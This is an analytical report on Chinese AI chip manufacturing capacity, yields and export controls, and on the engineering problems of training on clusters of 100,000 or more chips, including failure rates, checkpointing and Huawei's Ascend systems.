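Designers usually speed up a chip of a given size by fitting more transistors (tiny switches) into it. Lithography machines print the transistors' patterns with light, and the most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print very fine lines in one exposure. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and builds up the finest patterns over several exposures. Each extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of error.

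SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips, fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only 20% and thinks SMIC will stay at roughly half of TSMC's density through 2030. It doubts that Chinese companies will have EUV machines of their own before then.

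For *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's N+3 process. They found that it matches the density of TSMC's N6, a process several generations old, but that SMIC accepted more complexity, lower efficiency and weaker process control to reach that density. Apple's low-power core was 20% faster than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. Some of that difference is due to Apple's better core design.

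Yield is harder to judge from outside because it doesn't show in a finished chip. If defects are scattered evenly across a wafer, larger dies are more likely to contain one:

share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137 mm² phone die and assumes a 70% yield, which implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. The table applies the same defect rate to larger dies.

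| Die | Area | Share of good dies | Good dies per 300 mm wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% | About 320 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 35% | About 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 18% | About 14 |
| Close to the largest possible | 800 mm² | 12% | About 8 |

This probably explains why Huawei gave the 950 series smaller processor dies than the 910C. Both chips use two dies, so at this defect rate a wafer yields about 25 of the newer chips or 7 of the older ones. Each newer chip is slower, but a wafer of them provides more than twice as much computing power. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, and its better yields made larger dies practical.

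The 70% figure is only an assumption, and some analysts expect much lower yields. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that low yields would make N+3 unviable for large data centre chips. A TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware also expected "significant yield challenges". But Huawei said in September that customers had installed more than 1,000 systems with 950-series chips, and Epoch AI thinks SMIC makes the processors in those chips with N+3. SMIC can evidently produce these dies in quantity, though perhaps at a cost that an unsubsidized company wouldn't accept.

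### Does SMIC have enough capacity?

Patel and colleagues are much more optimistic about processor dies than about memory. They put SMIC's capacity for its most advanced processes at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They think Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM. That would be 3.8 million H100-equivalents, or about a sixth of Nvidia's output.

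The yield table gives a rough estimate of how many wafers Huawei needs. Epoch AI's figure of 1.07 million 950-series chips requires 2.14 million good dies. At 50 good dies per wafer, that takes about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6% of SemiAnalysis's capacity estimate for 2026. Even if only a tenth of the dies worked, Huawei would need about a fifth of that capacity. Processor dies would be scarcer than HBM only if SMIC had far fewer wafers than SemiAnalysis estimates or gave Huawei a small share of them.

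Other companies want those wafers too. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) call SMIC's capacity a more immediate problem for China than chip design, but they don't compare it with memory. SMIC's capacity could well limit production for a small designer that Huawei outbids, or of a chip like the 950PR that needs no HBM, while memory limits production of the chips that matter most for training.

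SMIC's financial results don't show how many AI chips China can make. The company used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*), but that percentage covers all its factories, most of which make less advanced chips. In the third quarter, revenue rose another 6.1% to a record $3.19 billion. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites strong demand for AI-related chips, but its examples are power, memory and controller chips, not AI processors.

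Huawei is also building its own chip factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, and they cite reports that its factories could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. No public evidence shows that this has happened. If it does, it will increase the supply of processors further but won't provide any HBM.

### Will Huawei's faster roadmap help?

On September 17, 2026, Huawei moved up the 960DT, the training version of its next chip, by three quarters to early 2027 (董, 2026, *华为全联接大会*). The 960PR is due in the third quarter of 2027, one quarter earlier than planned, followed by the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR's 4-bit speed will be double what Huawei's earlier plan suggested.

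A week later, Somala and Bye (2026) accounted for Huawei's new roadmap in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, published by Epoch AI. Huawei had raised its target from a fourfold to a sevenfold improvement over two generations. Somala and Bye still expect it to stay about four years behind Nvidia through 2030, in both chip speed and total computing power produced.

Based on Huawei's old roadmap, Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia would have a ninefold lead in computing power per gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028. The new roadmap could reduce that lead, but much of the improvement comes from number formats with fewer bits, which help only if developers can train in them. Launching chips earlier also doesn't increase the supply of HBM, and each 960DT may need three times as much of it as a 950DT. Huawei admitted at the same event that supply couldn't keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei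 pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack processor dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. This fits more transistors into the same footprint and shortens some of the wires between them. Huawei says its first phone chip to use the method has 54% more transistors per square millimetre. AI chips are harder to stack because they are larger and produce far more heat. In Epoch AI's example, half of the two-die stacks of the phone chip would work, but only about 1% of stacks made from two 800 mm² dies would.

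China can still import much of the equipment needed for stacking, so Huawei's plan is less exposed to export controls than a denser process would be. But Epoch AI doesn't expect a stacked Ascend until 2030, and Nvidia plans to stack denser dies in 2028. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* reports SemiAnalysis's warning that Huawei counts the transistors in every layer but the area of only one. By that method, AMD's MI450X already exceeds the density Huawei is aiming for in 2031. A stacked chip also needs more working processor dies, so LogicFolding would make each chip faster without necessarily increasing the total computing power SMIC can supply.

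### How much do other Chinese designers add?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power in Chinese-designed AI chips. If that holds in 2026, all Chinese designers will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's output. The percentage would be lower if it were measured against all US designers, because Google and Amazon also design large numbers of AI chips.

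Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and Biren are all increasing production, and Patel and colleagues suggest that Huawei's own factories could free capacity at SMIC for them. Cambricon's chips are popular with ByteDance, but the company has so far been short of parts, and Popa reports that its latest sales fell below expectations as chip supply tightened.

These companies compete with Huawei for the same HBM and much of the same SMIC capacity. When memory is the limit, Huawei can't use the HBM that goes to Cambricon, so having more designers doesn't lead to many more chips with HBM. The other designers could add to the total if they used memory more efficiently or had chips made abroad, but the November rule tightened checks on foreign foundries.

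### Would tighter limits on chipmaking tools reduce output?

China can still buy some of the DUV machines that SMIC needs. In 2025, Patel and colleagues pointed out that the NXT:1980, made by the Dutch company ASML, can produce 7 nm-class processors and that even some SMIC factories could import it. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban sales to China of all immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind, including the NXT:1980.

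The bill is now part of the Senate's defence bill. According to the specialist blog *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), the Senate version would also stop ASML from servicing machines already in China, where an estimated 350 advanced ones are operating. A sales ban would make it slower to build new capacity, whereas a servicing ban could reduce existing output as machines wore out or needed parts. Both would affect memory as well as processors, because memory makers also use immersion machines. The effect on memory is probably the larger risk for Chinese AI chips, since CXMT has to expand HBM production about twentyfold from its late-2025 level to reach the rate Epoch AI expects by the end of 2028.

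The bill would give allied countries 150 days to adopt matching controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits*. Chinese companies could use that time to stockpile machines and parts, as they stockpiled HBM when they had less than a month. CXMT also stockpiled tools in 2024, when it expected new restrictions.

Allied governments are resisting the MATCH Act. The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Chinese state media outlet People's Daily Online reports in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) that Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" shortly before a summit on December 2. The EU's trade commissioner had raised serious concerns on November 30. Congress had not passed the bill by early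 December. Even if it becomes law, its effect on Chinese output will depend on how quickly Chinese toolmakers can supply replacements and how long engineers can keep existing machines running without ASML.

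## What makes a cluster of 100,000 or more chips hard to run?

As a cluster grows, its chips spend more of their time exchanging data, and parts fail more often. American developers have these problems too, but a developer with slower chips needs more of them for the same training run, so it runs into the problems on smaller runs.

### How do developers split the work?

Developers can divide training among chips in four main ways, and large runs combine several. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one run in unusual detail, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100s at Meta. The model had 405 billion parameters in 126 layers, which work one after another.

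Meta split the training text among 128 copies of the model, which had to exchange gradients at every step. Each copy was too big for one chip, so Meta spread it over 128 chips. It cut the model's 126 layers into 16 consecutive stages, called a pipeline, and each stage passed its results to the next. It also split every layer among eight chips, which each computed part of the layer's result and had to combine the parts before the next layer could start.

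Mixture-of-experts models can also be split by expert. Different chips hold different parts of a layer, called experts, and each token's data travels to the chips that hold its experts and back. Any chip may need to exchange data with any other, and an expert that receives too many tokens can overload its chip while other chips wait.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives formulas for the traffic each split creates. The table applies them to Meta's layout, at two bytes per number.

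| Split | What the chips exchange | When | Data per chip per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| By data | Gradients | Once a step | 13 GB |
| By pipeline stage | Intermediate results | Between one stage and the next, in both directions | 1 GB |
| Within a layer | Partial results | At every layer, in both directions | 115 GB |
| By expert | Intermediate results for each token | At every layer with experts, in both directions | None (Llama 3 had no experts) |

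An H100 can send 450 GB per second to the other chips in its server, but only 50 GB per second to the rest of Meta's cluster. Sending the 115 GB therefore takes a quarter of a second inside a server and would take 2.3 seconds across the network, in a training step that lasted about six seconds. So Meta kept each group of eight chips inside one server. It sent the gradients the furthest, because the chips can exchange most of them while still computing.

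*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how DeepSeek coped with slower links between chips. The company trained on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made to comply with US export rules. The H800's links inside a server run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, counting both directions. During training, DeepSeek avoided splitting individual layers across chips and instead divided the model by pipeline stage and by expert.

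Pipelines create little traffic but leave chips idle, because the last stage has nothing to do until the first results arrive. In a simple pipeline, the idle share is:

idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + pieces of text)

On 16,384 chips, each copy of Meta's model received 16 texts per step. With 16 stages and one text processed at a time, the chips would have been idle for 15/31 of the time, or 48%. Meta reduced this by giving each group of chips several separate slices of the model, so that work reached every group sooner. With four slices per group, for example, the idle share would fall to 19%. Newer schedules can remove nearly all the idle time, but they need more memory and must divide each copy's batch into at least twice as many pieces as there are stages.

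### Why can't a developer just keep adding chips?

With Meta's layout, a larger cluster would soon have more copies of the model than texts to train them on in each step. Each Llama 3 step used a batch of about 16 million tokens, or 2,048 texts. On 400,000 chips, the same layout would have 3,125 copies of the model, so a third of them would have no text to process.

A larger batch would keep them busy, but only up to a point. A batch is a sample of text that gives an estimate of the best change to the parameters. Once the estimate is good, a bigger sample hardly improves it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this approximation:

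progress per step = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

The noise scale measures how much the gradient varies from one text to another. When the batch size equals the noise scale, a training step makes half the greatest possible progress. Doubling the batch size raises this to two thirds, so twice the computation per step gives only a third more progress.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the limit at which larger batches start to make training worse. The team took saved copies of two small models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and briefly continued training each with different batch sizes. The limit was similar for both models. It started near zero, rose quickly during training and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. A formula in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025)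 calculates the limit from the amount of training text and gives about 36 million tokens for a run on 15 trillion tokens, but that paper applied it only to runs about a hundredth as long.

The limit also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) tested Nvidia's versions of two newer optimizers on models with up to 72 billion parameters. The newer optimizers worked well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while the usual optimizer, AdamW, got worse. Mixture-of-experts models should tolerate large batches more easily, because each expert processes only a small part of the batch.

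With 100 million tokens, each copy on the 400,000-chip cluster would get about four texts. On the 1.3 million Ascend 910Cs needed to match that cluster, each copy would get about one. A larger model eases the limit because each copy occupies more chips, so a developer needs fewer copies.

Delay also limits training speed, because steps and layers must run in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that one matrix multiplication, the basic operation in a layer, takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication. With four per layer, a Llama 3 step takes at least about 4.5 milliseconds. Meta planned for 1.2 million steps, so even with unlimited chips the run would have taken at least an hour and a half. That minimum is far below the months that large runs take.

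Bandwidth becomes a problem well before runs become impossible. For a three-month run on H100 servers, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that utilization would start to fall at about 10^28 FLOP and that runs above 10^31 FLOP would be impossible. A 90-day run on 400,000 GB300-class chips reaches about a quarter of the 10^28 threshold. That threshold is a rough estimate, since doubling the assumed batch size of 4 million tokens would quadruple it. Connecting larger groups of chips with fast links would raise it to around 10^30 FLOP.

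Measured efficiency losses from adding chips are still small. Llama 3's utilization fell from 43% on 8,192 chips to 41% on 16,384 with the same batch size. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports about 450 trillion operations per second per chip in a test on about 98,000 H100s, compared with 400 for Llama 3. The models differed, but Meta's engineers evidently kept 98,000 chips busy as long as nothing broke.

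### How often does something break?

Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3's pre-training, or one every 3.1 hours. About 78% came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. If each chip causes interruptions at the same rate, the time between them shrinks in proportion to the size of the cluster:

3.1 hours × 16,384 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 30 minutes

For 400,000 chips, the result is just under 8 minutes. The next table applies the same calculation to newer evidence. Salpekar and colleagues describe a later Meta run and give the failure rate they expect with 100,000 chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 55 days on a small cluster of B200s, and *FFTrainer* (2025) gives typical times between failures for a single chip.

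| Evidence | Chips observed | Interval with 100,000 chips | Interval with 400,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 30 min | 8 min |
| Later Meta run | About 32,000 | 50 min | 13 min |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 chips | Not stated | 18 min | 5 min |
| Beam, 103 recoveries | 6,144 | 19 min | 5 min |
| B200 cluster | 504 | 23 min | 6 min |
| Typical chip, 80,000–100,000 hours | Not stated | 48–60 min | 12–15 min |

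The B200 figure is based on about 17 failures and leaves out faults that the chip's driver software doesn't report. Meta's 18-minute figure implies almost three times as many failures per chip as its 32,000-chip run had, so the failure rate in a smaller run can be a poor predictor of the rate in a larger one. Network parts also fail. According to *MCCL* (2026), even if each chip's network link lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 chips would lose a link within half an hour.

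None of these rates come from Huawei's chips. If each Ascend 910C failed as often as one of Llama 3's H100s, a run on 265,000 of them would stop every 11 minutes. At the same rate per chip, a run on the 80,000 GB300s that could do the same work would stop every 38 minutes. High-bandwidth memory may be a particular weakness, because it caused 23% of the interruptions in Meta's later run, more than any other part, and Chinese manufacturers are still new to making it.

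Some faults don't stop the job. A part that slows down without failing can delay every chip for thousands of steps before anyone finds it. Faulty chips can also produce wrong numbers without any error message. Meta once traced such a fault to 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion, that had suddenly become enormous. Finding the causes of numerical errors took several hours to several days. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that a software bug made failed network cards look like stalls, and that the job sat idle until a timer ended it.

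### How much time do failures cost?

Developers regularly save the state of a run, because a failure destroys all the work since the last saved copy, or checkpoint. Saving often wastes time on saving, and saving rarely loses more work at each failure. If failures strike at random, each one destroys half an interval's work on average:

share of time lost ≈ save time ÷ interval + interval ÷ (2 × time between failures)

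The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives a standard rule:

interval ≈ √(2 × save time × time between failures)

The table uses Llama 3's failure rate. "Save time" means only the time that training has to pause.

| Chips | One-minute saves | Time lost | Five-second saves | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | Every 19 min | 10% | Every 5.6 min | 3% |
| 100,000 | Every 8 min | 26% | Every 2.2 min | 7% |
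| 400,000 | Every 4 min | About 50% | Every 1.1 min | 15% |

The rule is only approximate when failures are this frequent, but faster saving clearly helps. Developers can greatly shorten the pause by letting the chips resume while the servers write the copy to storage. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes Nvidia doing this.

Restarting a job after a failure takes longer on larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that a restart on 98,000 chips took up to 10 minutes, even after much work to speed it up. Reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first step after a restart could also take several minutes, instead of the usual 20 seconds. If a failure comes every 18 minutes and each restart takes 10, only 8 minutes of every 18 are productive, or 44%. On 400,000 chips, a 10-minute restart would be longer than the average time between failures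 at either Llama 3's failure rate or Meta's newer one.

Meta stopped restarting the whole run whenever a chip failed. It divided the 98,000 chips into 12 groups of 8,192, each with a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group drops out and the other 11 keep training. Once repaired, the group gets the latest parameters from a healthy group instead of a checkpoint. Relying on checkpoints would be a problem because Meta saves one only every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, and failures are expected more often than that.

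Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this method raises productive time from 44% to 80%. In each 18-minute cycle, all 12 groups work for 8 minutes, 11 work for 7 minutes, and everything stalls for 3. In the test, the cluster stalled for about three minutes when a group failed and for another 100 seconds when it returned. The engineers have since found ways to remove about half of the first stall, which would cut the total to around the three minutes used in the calculation, but they haven't repeated the test at full size. The method didn't noticeably harm the results of small models trained on 256 chips.

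Even with this method, a cluster of 400,000 chips would lose much of its time to stalls. With a failure every 4.5 minutes and a three-minute stall after each one, the whole cluster would be idle two thirds of the time. At the lower per-chip failure rate of Meta's 32,000-chip run, it would be idle about a quarter of the time. A developer using that many chips for one run would therefore need much shorter stalls, more reliable hardware, or both.

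Failures are a much smaller problem at the cluster sizes that developers have described most often. Meta's 32,000-chip run was productive 95–97% of the time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports productive time of up to 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. ByteDance keeps spare machines ready and quickly removes a whole group of suspect machines instead of searching for the exact fault. In its tests on 16,384 GPUs, the spare machines made recovery up to 11 times as fast. A leading Chinese developer therefore already has much of the necessary skill, at least with GPUs.

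Operators need time to learn how to recover quickly from failures on new hardware. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators of an immature type. In March 2025, operators handled every failure by hand, and recovery took two and a half hours on average. By July, automatic tools had cut this to under 10 minutes. A developer moving to Ascend chips might have to go through a similar learning period on a much larger cluster.

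### Do Huawei's larger systems make up for weaker chips?

The table compares Nvidia's and Huawei's scale-up domains (groups of chips connected by the fastest links). The figures come from Epoch AI and count data in one direction only.

| System | Chips | Bandwidth per chip | Full speed between any chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 900 GB/s | Yes |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 400 GB/s | Yes |
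| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1,000 GB/s | No |

The 910C is slower than Nvidia's GB300 and needs less data to stay busy, so the 400 GB/s each chip gets in CloudMatrix is less of a limit than it appears. Relative to its 16-bit speed, a 910C in CloudMatrix has 1.4 times the bandwidth that a GB300 has inside its rack. A job on 384 GB300s has to cross between racks, where each chip has only 100 GB/s. Compared with that link, the 910C has about 13 times the bandwidth relative to its speed. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper by Huawei's engineers, reports that CloudMatrix's bandwidth falls by less than 3% when data moves from one server to another.

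A chip in Huawei's SuperPoD can send 1,000 GB/s into the network, but the data may meet congestion on the way to another pod. The SuperPoD has eight pods, each with 16 racks of 64 chips. In Nvidia's rack, by contrast, each of the 72 chips has a direct link to each of 18 switches, so all of them can send at full speed at once. A switch has a limited number of ports, so connecting thousands of chips takes several layers of switches. Every layer must carry the full traffic if distant chips are to communicate as fast as neighbours. Huawei needs less switching capacity because it links neighbouring chips directly and makes more distant ones share connections.

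Epoch AI points out that Huawei hasn't published the system's bisection bandwidth, the speed at which one half can send data to the other. Without it, outsiders can't tell how well a job spread over all 8,192 chips would run. If developers can keep the heaviest traffic between neighbours, the shared links may matter little. Splitting the model by expert could suit the design, because this method sends many small messages and spreads a large model over many chips' memory.

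Large systems also need a lot of equipment besides chips. In *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, Liao cites figures of 6,912 optical modules for one CloudMatrix, or 18 per chip. These modules turn electrical signals into light for the fibre-optic links, whereas Nvidia's GB200 rack uses copper cables inside. CloudMatrix draws 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for the GB200 rack, and uses 2.3 times as much power for the same amount of arithmetic. In the SuperPoD, 32 of the 160 cabinets contain only communication equipment.

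A larger cluster has more parts that can fail. A cluster of 100,000 Ascend 910Cs built from CloudMatrix systems would have about 1.8 million optical modules. If each lasted five years on average, one would fail every minute and a half. The training run has to survive most of those failures, or the cluster would be useless. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes software that keeps training going through link failures that make Nvidia's standard library hang. Huawei's *UB-Mesh* (2025) claims that a network like the SuperPoD's is available 7.2% more of the time than a conventional one and twice as cost-efficient, partly because it needs fewer switches and optical modules.

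A larger fast domain can also mean that each broken chip idles more working ones. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) simulates a cluster in which groups of 64 chips share each layer. If 0.1% of the chips fail, each in a different group, and each failure idles the other 63 chips in its group, about 6% of the cluster stops. In groups of 384, the loss would be about 38%. Developers can reduce this loss by splitting each layer across only part of a domain.

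### Can one run use several sites, or different makes of chip?

Meta's 98,000 H100s were in four buildings. A message between buildings took 30 times as long as one within a rack, and the links between buildings couldn't carry all the traffic the chips could produce, so Meta kept each copy of the model in one building and sent only gradients between buildings. The buildings were close together, and the full-size test was short.

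Distance alone adds little time to exchanging gradients between sites. Light travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond, so a site 1,000 kilometres away adds 5 milliseconds each way to a step that lasts many seconds. Splitting each layer across the two sites would be far too slow, because Llama 3 would require about 500 exchanges in a row for each piece of text, which would add 2.5 seconds of travel time.

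The connection between sites also needs relatively little capacity, because each site can add up its own gradients first and then send a single set. Meta used four bytes per number for Llama 3's gradients, so each site would send 1.6 terabytes per step. Sending that in six seconds takes about 2.2 terabits per second, or roughly the combined capacity of the network links of six H100s in Meta's cluster. In practice it would take more, because most gradients are ready only late in the step.

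The same arithmetic applies to Chinese sites, but no Chinese run across sites on the scale of Meta's is well documented. There is also little American evidence on runs across distant sites.

A cluster that mixes chips from different makers is harder to run. If every chip gets an equal share of the work, the faster ones wait for the slowest at each step. In a cluster with equal numbers of Nvidia B300s and Ascend 910Cs, the B300s would run at the 910Cs' pace, and the cluster would deliver less than half its rated speed. In principle, giving each B300 about three times as much text as each 910C would solve this. *Heddle* (2026) is part of the research on planning such uneven splits for mixed GPU clusters.

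Nvidia and Huawei chips also run different software and have different amounts of memory. The 910C lacks the 8-bit floating-point format that B300s can use for training, so either the B300s would have to use a slower format or the two halves of the cluster would calculate in different formats. It would be simplest to keep each copy of the model on one make of chip and exchange only gradients between copies. Engineers would still have to make the two kinds of chip communicate quickly and check that small differences in rounding don't harm the model.

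Reinforcement learning avoids many of these difficulties because most of its chips generate attempts independently. A developer could generate attempts on Ascend chips and update the model on Nvidia chips, even at another site. Failures also stop the job less often. When a machine generating attempts for Beam failed, the system moved its work to a healthy one, and only a failure among the chips updating the model required a restart. Those made up fewer than a fifth of the chips used for Beam's reinforcement learning. With the same proportion on 100,000 chips, failures at Llama 3's rate would stop the job about every three hours instead of every 30 minutes.

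## Have large models been trained on Chinese chips?

Yes, and the model trained on the most Chinese chips is LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that the delivery company Meituan released on June 30, 2026. Meituan says it trained the model from scratch on more than 50,000 of these chips. The run took about 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as Beam's pre-training but only a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP mark that xAI's Grok-3 had passed in February 2025.

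A claim that a model was "trained on" Chinese chips may refer to only part of its training. A developer can pre-train a model on Nvidia chips, do some of the post-training on Huawei's Ascend chips, and truthfully say that Ascends helped train it. Pre-training is a harder test of the chips because thousands of them have to stay synchronized for weeks.

### Huawei and iFlytek

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu Team, is the most detailed published account of training on the company's Ascend chips. It describes a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, trained on about 6,000 chips. The cluster reached 30.0% utilization and processed 1.46 million tokens per second. An earlier setup with about 4,000 chips reached 18.9% utilization and 0.61 million tokens per second, so the team raised throughput per chip by about 60%.

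Much of the team's work was fitting the model to the chip. They simulated around 10,000 model designs on the Ascend 910B and built the one predicted to run fastest. The simulation predicted 15.5 seconds for a training step that took 17.2. Ascends can do a lot of arithmetic relative to how fast they can move data, so they work best with wide layers, which need more calculation per number fetched. The team also chose layer sizes that divide evenly into the 16 × 16 blocks the chip multiplies.

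The rest was systems engineering. The team rearranged the traffic between experts so that most of it stayed inside a server, where the links are faster. They also gave each group of chips two separate slices of the model, which cut pipeline idle time from 19% to 10.5%. To save memory on the chips, they recalculated some intermediate results as needed and stored others in the server's ordinary memory. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that the same methods raised utilization by 35% for a smaller Huawei model.

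A utilization of 30% is at the bottom of the range Epoch AI considers typical for large runs, and well above Beam's 18–21%. But Huawei designed the chip and wrote its software, so other developers would probably find 30% harder to reach. The cluster was also small. Its 6,000 910Bs have the same total rated speed as about 2,000 H100s. At 1.46 million tokens per second, it would have needed nine months to process the text that LongCat-2.0 trained on.

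The speech technology company iFlytek started earlier, but outsiders know less about its runs. According to 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, iFlytek trained all of its Spark models on Ascends, including Spark V3.5, the first model in the hundred-billion-parameter class trained on a Chinese cluster. iFlytek's first Ascend cluster had about 10,000 chips, and its second, now mostly in service, is in the 30,000-chip class. Huawei assigned several hundred people to the project in 2023, and at its peak more than a thousand engineers were working at iFlytek's headquarters in Hefei. This support matters as much as the chip count, because few developers could expect that much help from Huawei.

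### What did DeepSeek train on Ascends?

The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek had tried to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 model, on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek reportedly couldn't complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers in its office, and went back to Nvidia chips for training while using Ascends for inference.

Reports conflict on whether DeepSeek used Chinese chips to train V4, its next major model. When DeepSeek released a preview on April 24, 2026, it said it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support it. *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reported that the larger version, V4-Pro, used Chinese chips only for inference. 数智前线 also cites press reports that V4 was still trained on Nvidia chips. But Reuters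 reported that some of the training was done on Ascends, according to Tech Buzz China, which examined the dispute in mid-2026, before the US rules changed in November.

These reports may conflict less than they seem to. DeepSeek could have pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips and used Ascends to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, which is much the same work as answering users. Ascends would then still have done "some of the training". Neither company has said which chips it used for which stage.

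In July, a transcript leaked online from a private session in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions for about four hours. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Bloomberg reported on July 25 that DeepSeek had paused its next fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated about the leak. This suggests the transcript is genuine, but some of its figures may still be wrong.

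The analyst Ryan Cunningham, who led Tech Buzz China's study, estimated that those 16,000 chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they ran mostly V4-Flash, the smaller version of the model, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if they ran only V4-Pro. He put demand from DeepSeek's paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. Depending on which version customers use, the chips could plausibly serve them and also handle much of DeepSeek's post-training. His demand estimate excludes DeepSeek's free chatbot, so there may be less capacity to spare.

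Post-training alone can improve a model substantially. On July 31, DeepSeek released a new V4-Flash with the same design and size as the April preview. DeepSeek says additional post-training was enough for the new model to beat the V4-Pro preview substantially on several coding and agent tests. It hasn't said which chips it used for the post-training.

The fleet may have been large enough to pre-train V4-Pro. The model is about as large as LongCat-2.0, so it may have needed a similar 10^25 FLOP. At the efficiency Cunningham assumes for Huawei's chips, 16,000 chips from the Ascend 950 series could do that in about two months. The timing is a stronger reason to doubt that they did. Liang referred to the 950 series, and Epoch AI dates mass production of the first 950s to early 2026, very late to pre-train a model released in April.

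### How did Meituan train LongCat-2.0?

Meituan is much clearer about which stages used Chinese chips. *LongCat-2.0*, the description published with the model, states that the full training run and the large-scale deployment both used "AI ASIC superpods", which are large groups of chips designed for one kind of work and connected by fast links. Pre-training covered more than 35 trillion tokens and took "millions of accelerator-days".

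LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. The exact number varies between 33 and 56 billion, because the model can send easy tokens to "experts" that do no calculation. The standard formula gives:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters would make the total 33 times too high. At 35% utilization with no lost time, a cluster of 400,000 GB300-class chips could do 10^25 FLOP in about eight hours.

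The parameters still have to fit in memory, which Meituan said was its main bottleneck. At two bytes each, they take up 3.2 terabytes, enough to fill 50 chips with 64 GB of memory each before storing anything else needed for training. Meituan's engineers divided the work in six ways, including one designed for a 135-billion-parameter table of common word sequences. They also recalculated some results instead of storing them. The superpods increased pre-training speed by about 30%, according to Meituan's technical blog, as summarized in Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026).

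Meituan also had to write software that Nvidia's customers can usually download. According to 数智前线, Meituan's team had been working on Chinese chips since 2023 and built its own versions of several basic routines, including those for attention and mixture-of-experts layers. Many of these are deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same output, down to the last bit. This makes it easier to find a chip that produces wrong numbers without reporting an error, because any difference between two identical calculations points to a fault.

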